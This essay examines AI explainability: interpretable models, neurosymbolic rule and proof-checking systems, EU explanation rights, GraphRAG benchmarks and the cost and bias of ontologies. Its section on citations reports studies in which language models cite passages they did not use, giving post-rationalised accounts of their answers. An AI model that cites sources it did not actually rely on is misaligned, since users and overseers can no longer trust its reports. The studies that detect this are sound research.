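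Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University (not to be confused with Rudden), thinks companies should stop explaining black-box models and stop using them for serious decisions. She argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that an explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model. If the simpler model agreed with the original in every case, the company could use it instead. Otherwise, it is wrong about some cases, and the vendor cannot know whether its own case is one of them.

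Rudin argues that, contrary to the usual objection, simple models are often as accurate as complex ones, or nearly so, when the data consists of meaningful columns, such as age or number of late deliveries. In her main example, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used for this purpose. She adds that when many different models fit the data almost equally well, one of them is probably simple.

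A scorecard is attractive because it gives a complete causal explanation of the score. The vendor starts with 5 points, loses 4 for lateness and 1 for being new, gains 1 for insurance, and ends with 1 when it needs 3. This arithmetic alone determines the decision, and the vendor can use it to work out that two late deliveries would have given it exactly 3 points.

It could also notice that an established, insured supplier with three late deliveries would get 3 points and pass, in breach of clause 4.2. If the company derived the points from past decisions, its buyers may have been forgiving late deliveries from suppliers they knew. People can find the conflict in the scorecard, but the scorecard does not prevent it and has no source record to show why a late delivery should lose a supplier one point.

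Some later studies question how much people gain from simple models. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell et al., 2022) tested people's understanding of models in two areas of public policy and found that black-box models with explanations could be as understandable as interpretable ones. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) gave people models that estimated apartment prices. Those who saw a simple, visible model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had more to take in. Neither result refutes Rudin's point that the explanation of a black box can be wrong, but people may still miss a model's mistakes when the explanation is faithful.

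Her approach also needs someone to fill in the columns. If the delivery records are emails and scanned notes, the company may use a language model to count the late deliveries and a scorecard to make the decision. The vendor can then follow every step except how the model counted four late deliveries.

### Symbols as facts, rules and checks

Neurosymbolic AI systems all contain both a neural network and explicit symbols, but otherwise have little in common. The important difference for the vendor is how they use the symbols.

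Some systems use a knowledge graph to supply facts. The graph might hold the four late deliveries, each with its date and delivery note, and a language model would write the letter from them. Hertling, in *Responsible AI with LLMs*, recommends language models as interfaces to knowledge graphs, either to extract facts from text or to turn a person's question into a formal query. But Hertling says few graphs apart from Wikidata, the store of facts run alongside Wikipedia, record a source for each fact, and many graph databases have no audit log to check when someone adds a false one. Even with perfect records, this arrangement does not explain the decision if the language model still weighs the facts.

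In other systems, rules make the decision. Clause 4.2 becomes a line of code that rejects any vendor with more than two late deliveries in a year, and the log shows the count, the limit and the clause. This gives the vendor a source record, a process record and a causal explanation. In *The GraphBRAIN Knowledge Graph Framework for XAI through Multistrategy Reasoning*, Ferilli, Bernasconi and Redavid want AI systems to explain themselves this way, by giving the full sequence of logical steps that led to the output. They contrast this with post-hoc explanations, which reconstruct a plausible route afterwards and may be wrong. They also criticize much neurosymbolic work for overloading the neural part until it produces something that only resembles reasoning.

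Their own system, GraphBRAIN, is designed to do more than apply fixed rules. One of its methods is abduction, which guesses a missing fact that would explain what the system has observed. If all four deliveries were late in the same week, it might suggest a port strike. The buyer could inspect this guess but would have to confirm it before excusing the vendor. Rules also have a simpler weakness, which is that they handle vague terms like "without reasonable excuse" badly, though they work well for precise ones like "more than two". Someone therefore has to interpret the difficult cases before the code runs.

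A third use of symbols is to check a neural network's answers. The network can produce an answer by any method, and a separate program tests it. The leading example is Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs as code. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, Leonardo de Moura wrote the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that programs were correct. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

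In the autumn of 2026, this became the way to confirm proofs that people could barely read. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes the 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. That proof came with a Lean version, but some of the others did not. When Aaronson wrote, almost no one had understood any of them. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the paper was impossible to read without help from AI.

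In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Mathematicians were already racing to simplify AI proofs by then, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

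These proofs weaken the idea that people must understand how an AI system works before they can rely on its answer. Lean does not show how the network found a proof, but the truth of the theorem does not depend on that. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, and they may want to understand the proof for its own sake.

For a purchasing decision, by contrast, a checker could confirm that rejection follows from clause 4.2 and four late deliveries, but not that the deliveries were late. Passing the check shows that the company was entitled to reject the vendor, but not that lateness was the reason. If the company enforced the clause against foreign vendors and waived it for local ones, every rejection would still pass, because each one follows from the policy.

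### Where Rudden's design fits

Rudden's system mostly uses symbols to supply facts, which a language model then puts into words. When her assistant for medics returns the exact text of a procedure, it is closer to a rule-based system. The design has no formal checker, and the evaluation tools she recommends do not provide formal proofs of the kind Lean checks.

In the vendor's case, her system would find clause 4.2, the page it is on and the four delivery notes. It is unclear from her published work which part of the system would then compare four with two. Comparing is listed as a separate operation in her company's logs, so ordinary code may do it. If so, the vendor gets everything the executed rule provides. If the language model does it, the vendor gets a well-sourced letter, but the reasons in it may not be the real ones. Experiments would be needed to find out how often such letters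 give the real reasons.

Ehsan and Riedl give her approach its best academic support. They argue that even if nobody can usefully examine the inside of a language model, a system built from separate modules lets people inspect what goes into the model and what comes out. They would also record what people do with the output. In one of their examples, a salesman follows an AI tool's price recommendation and loses the client. He might have hesitated if he had seen that more than 65% of his colleagues had rejected the tool's advice. The rejected vendor needs that sort of record too, because even a perfect file on its own case could fail to show that the company had waived clause 4.2 for everyone else.

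## Where the views part and what the evidence shows

Rudden's case depends on three testable claims: that a record of sources explains a decision, that ontologies make answers more accurate than ordinary retrieval does, and that organisations can afford to build them.

### Citations that the model did not use

The toy-shop assistant might cite the safety sheet for an answer that really came from its language model's training. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. Most earlier tests missed it because they checked only whether the cited passage supported the statement.

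Researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to cite its sources. After the model answered a question, they copied a few words of its answer onto the end of another passage and asked again. A model that cites passages for their meaning should not cite one because of a stray phrase such as "Emperor penguin". Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when they had chosen it at random, and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited.

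The 57% figure from Wallat and colleagues is how often the one model they tested cited a document planted as bait, not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports it as the share of citations in current systems that are post-rationalised, and Wallat and colleagues use similar wording in their abstract.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and added a comparison run without the planted words, which the original test lacked. The planted words drew the citation for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 3% on a set about other web pages. In one case, the model answered correctly that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited the article about him. When the researchers pasted four words of that answer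 into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. They also tested three versions of the model that other teams had trained to search for correct answers. None cited more faithfully, probably because the training rewarded correct answers and did not penalize wrong citations.

Khan and Bhuyan admit that a model that cites the altered passage may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage does contain the words. Evidence from inside a model makes this explanation less reassuring. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same question with a helpful document and with an irrelevant one, then swapped parts of the model's internal activity between the two runs to see which parts made it cite. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared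 in the document. Activity at the point where the model gave its answer mattered less than they had expected.

All three models are small or old by late-2026 standards, and most of the questions were simple and factual, so these rates may not apply to a current model working from clinical guidelines. The rates also matter only for answers that a language model writes in Rudden's system, because when the system returns stored text, that text is itself the source.

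*The Deterministic Horizon* describes a test that could settle the matter for a particular system. If a compliance assistant cites paragraph 7 of a document, the citation counts only if removing that paragraph changes the assistant's ruling. This test can be too harsh. If paragraph 12 repeats the rule, removing paragraph 7 changes nothing, even though the assistant used it. Testers could avoid this problem by changing the rule everywhere it appears. Bast AI is well placed to try this because its saved versions would let it replay last month's questions with one rule changed. If it published how often the answers changed as they should, readers would have much better evidence than page references alone.

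### What European law requires

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit as too poor. The customer asked how the company had reached that rating. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that it may be appropriate to tell customers how far different data would have changed the result, but that handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

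The word "actually" matters because a source record can show which data the company used, but even a letter with perfect citations would fall short if the real reason for the refusal was something else. But nothing in the ruling suggests that a company must explain a model's neurons. If the company decided by applying a written rule, the kind of file Rudden wants would probably satisfy the judges better than technical documents.

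The customer's right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, which protects people, not companies, so the rejected vendor in Rudden's story could use it only if the vendor was an individual. The right applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court reads this broadly and counts a credit score as a decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

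Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* reproduces the wording, which limits the right to people who believe a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, and to most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk. These include systems for hiring, education and credit, but not for choosing suppliers.

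Rudden told Rasmus in May 2026 that the Act's deadline for high-risk systems was 2 August. That was the law at the time, but the EU postponed the deadline six days beforehand. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the main duties for listed systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers employment, education and credit.

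It is unclear whether the amendment also postpones Article 86. The amendment postpones the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its original date of 2 August 2026, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, seems to stand. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part. Someone refused a loan today may therefore have a right that depends on a definition not yet in force, and would be safer relying on the data protection ruling.

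### Accuracy against ordinary retrieval

Some of the strongest figures in favour of ontologies come from Juan Sequeda and colleagues at data.world, a company that sold knowledge-graph software. In *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (2023), they had GPT-4 turn business questions into database queries. It got 16.7% right when it queried the tables directly and 54.2% when it queried a knowledge graph of the same data, with an ontology that described the business. In *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering* (2024), they raised accuracy to 72.55% by adding a program that checked each query against the ontology and sent faulty ones back to the model for repair. The program could catch, for example, a query that looked for the premium on a claim when the ontology attached premiums to policies.

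These results are now mainly of historical interest, since current models write far better queries than GPT-4 did. They also don't show how much of the gain came from the ontology itself. The graph included a description of what the data meant, which GPT-4 didn't have when it was given only the tables, and a page explaining the data in plain English might have helped too.

Two later studies come closer to Rudden's claim because they use documents. Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, and Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to use Graphs in RAG*, compared plain retrieval with several methods that first turn the documents into a graph. One of the better methods, HippoRAG2, uses the graph to choose passages and then gives the language model their original text. The table shows its scores out of 100:

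| Questions | Plain retrieval | HippoRAG2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts from Wikipedia (Han and colleagues) | 64.8 | 61.0 |
| Mostly facts combined from several news articles (Han and colleagues) | 67.0 | 70.3 |
| Single facts from old novels (Xiang and colleagues) | 60.9 | 60.1 |
| Reasoning about old novels (Xiang and colleagues) | 42.9 | 53.4 |
| Single facts from cancer guidelines (Xiang and colleagues) | 64.7 | 66.3 |
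| Reasoning about cancer guidelines (Xiang and colleagues) | 58.6 | 62.0 |

The graph helps most when the answer depends on facts from different places, such as a nursing student's request for practice questions for the third exam. It helps little with a question like "What is the minimum age for the Oak Train?" The cancer guidelines are the closest match here to Bast AI's handbook for medics, and the graph's advantage is only two or three points on those guidelines.

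Graphs did worst when they replaced the text. When Han and colleagues gave the language model only the extracted facts, in the subject-relation-object form of the toy-shop table, its score on the Wikipedia questions fell to 34.3. One reason is that the software captured only about two thirds of the people, places and things that were answers in the graph. Rudden's system also risks missing facts whenever it extracts them from a book.

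Graph methods can also retrieve too much irrelevant material. *LinearRAG* (2025) reports that two of them found somewhat more of the necessary evidence than plain retrieval, but that their material scored 37% to 55% for relevance, against 63% for plain retrieval. A question about the impacts of climate change might bring back passages on economic policy because the graph links the two. Rudden objects that ordinary retrieval treats closeness in meaning as relevance, but closeness in a graph can mislead in much the same way.

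Software built all of these graphs and no expert corrected them, so the results may underrate a carefully made ontology. Han and colleagues found that the quality of the graph affects accuracy. When a larger language model wrote the answers, accuracy on the news questions was 65.8% without a graph, 71.2% with a graph built by a weaker model and 75.1% with one built by a stronger model. A proper test of Rudden's claim would compare plain retrieval, an automatically built graph and an ontology checked by experts, using the same documents, questions and language model for each. It would also report how many hours the experts spent.

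### Knowing when not to answer

Rudden's toy-shop assistant tells customers when the shop does not have a toy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests whether language models similarly decline to answer when they cannot answer correctly from memory. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. In posts from the autumn of 2026, the firm reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort, but 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon. If two models each answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, one with a 59% rate would give about 24 wrong answers to the remaining 40, while one with a 4% rate would give one or two.

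Such rates mean little unless readers know how they were measured. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own hallucination figure for the earlier GPT-6 Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours of the model's launch. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers showed its best estimate of the model's performance. OpenAI's figure is a different measure from the 59%, so the two do not conflict.

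The range supports Rudden's view that a company cannot count on a model to indicate when it lacks an answer. It also weakens her view that models are commodities. She told Rasmus that, apart from an organisation's ontologies, "everything else is interchangeable". But if a company switched from Argon to Astra, its assistant might guess far more often when a question fell outside the company's documents.

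Han and colleagues also included questions that the documents could not answer. Plain retrieval got 96% of these right, and the system that saw only extracted facts got nearly 99%. This is some support for the toy shop, although the same system was the worst at questions that did have answers. A graph method that worked from broad summaries got only 19% of the unanswerable questions right.

### Rudden's own figures

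Rudden says her approach cuts computing by 70%, because an explicit ontology lets the system send the language model less text. She does not say what she is comparing it with. If the alternative is to paste a whole handbook into every request, ordinary retrieval would also leave out most of that text. In Xiang and colleagues' tests on novels, plain retrieval used an average of 879 tokens per question, HippoRAG2 used 1,008, and the graph method with the highest usage averaged 331,375.

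Building a graph also takes computing. On a set of long documents, Han and colleagues counted 220.6 million tokens in total for HippoRAG2 and 32.9 million for plain retrieval, and most of the difference came from building the graph. If an organisation used ten million tokens to build its graph and then saved 7,000 of the 10,000 tokens each question previously took, it would recover the ten million after about 1,430 questions, a number a hospital might reach in a week and a small charity might never reach.

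Her second figure, eight weeks to production, measures human time. She told Rasmus that a customer can be running in minutes, but that its experts need eight weeks to work through ten questions, such as who the users are, which sources to avoid and what could go wrong. These are sensible questions that would help most software projects. She does not say how many experts take part or for how many hours, so readers cannot work out the cost. The nursing course, the success she describes in most detail, took a year.

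Rudden says that half the students in two courses were dropping out, and that the project reduced dropout by 30% and avoided $3.2 million in costs. Dropout fell from 50% to 35% if the reduction is relative, or to 20% if she means percentage points. If there were 200 students, the project would have kept 30 extra students at a saving of about $107,000 each, or 60 at about $53,000 each. She doesn't give the number of students or explain how she calculated the cost.

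She also mentions no comparison group. Colleges tend to look for help after an unusually bad year, and the next year is often better anyway. New teachers or stricter admissions could also explain an improvement. A fair trial would randomly assign students to the ontology-based assistant, to the same language model with ordinary search over the same textbook and syllabus, or to no AI and only a printed sheet showing which weeks and topics each exam covers. If the sheet worked nearly as well as the ontology-based assistant, Rudden would be right about the value of organising knowledge, but the college would not need her software.

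### Building and upkeep

Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to write down common sense as logical statements, is the best-known warning about cost. Lenat began in 1984 and soon estimated that it would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Yuxi Liu's history *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) reports that the project eventually took about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and did not achieve the general intelligence Lenat had hoped for.

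Rudden's projects are far smaller, since a nursing course does not need an ontology of everyday knowledge. A better comparison is SNOMED CT, a medical terminology of more than 350,000 concepts used by hospitals in many countries. It shows that a large ontology can last if many organisations share the cost. But its maintainers publish a new international edition every month, so anyone who builds on it has to keep up with the changes. A company with an ontology of its own purchasing rules has to maintain it alone.

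Language models may make the first draft of an ontology much cheaper. In *Ontology Generation using Large Language Models* (2025), Lippolis and colleagues gave models requirements for ten ontologies, written as user stories and questions each ontology should be able to answer. With the better of their prompting methods, OpenAI's o1-preview modelled the requirements better than novice ontology engineers, although it made some common mistakes and its quality varied. Newer models probably do better. Experts would still have to check the draft, and that may be the most expensive part for a hospital, because the people who can spot a wrong link between a drug and a condition are the people it can least spare.

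### Whose view an ontology contains

Until 1973, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. An assistant with an ontology based on that manual would have repeated this to patients and cited the source accurately. In *Debiasing Knowledge Graphs* (2018), Janowicz and colleagues discuss how bias can come from the data in a graph, the ontology that organises it and the software that draws conclusions from both.

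The same example also shows the advantage of writing such views down. Campaigners could point to the entry and demand its removal, and the association removed it. A language model may have learned the same prejudice from thousands of old books, and there would be no single line to delete. This is a good argument for ontologies, but only if the people they affect can read them and have some way to object.

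Johnson calls formalising an ontology a political choice and recommends that organisations compare the perspectives of people in different positions before they make it. Rudden proposes keeping many ontologies. She describes them as lenses that would let staff look at the same knowledge base in terms of patient safety, regulation or cost. Cyc's engineers similarly divided their statements into "microtheories", each of which had to be internally consistent but could contradict the others.

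This lets different views coexist, but it multiplies the work. If ten teams each need eight weeks of their experts' time, the hospital has to find eighty weeks. It also favours groups with the time and standing to get an ontology made. The pharmacologists and the billing department would probably each have one, but the night porters and the patients' families might not.

A hospital could at least find out how much the choice of ontology matters. It could ask the system the same hundred questions under the nurses' ontology and again under the managers', then read the answers that differ. Staff could discuss three differences informally, but forty would mean the hospital has a disagreement to settle before it lets the assistant answer patients.
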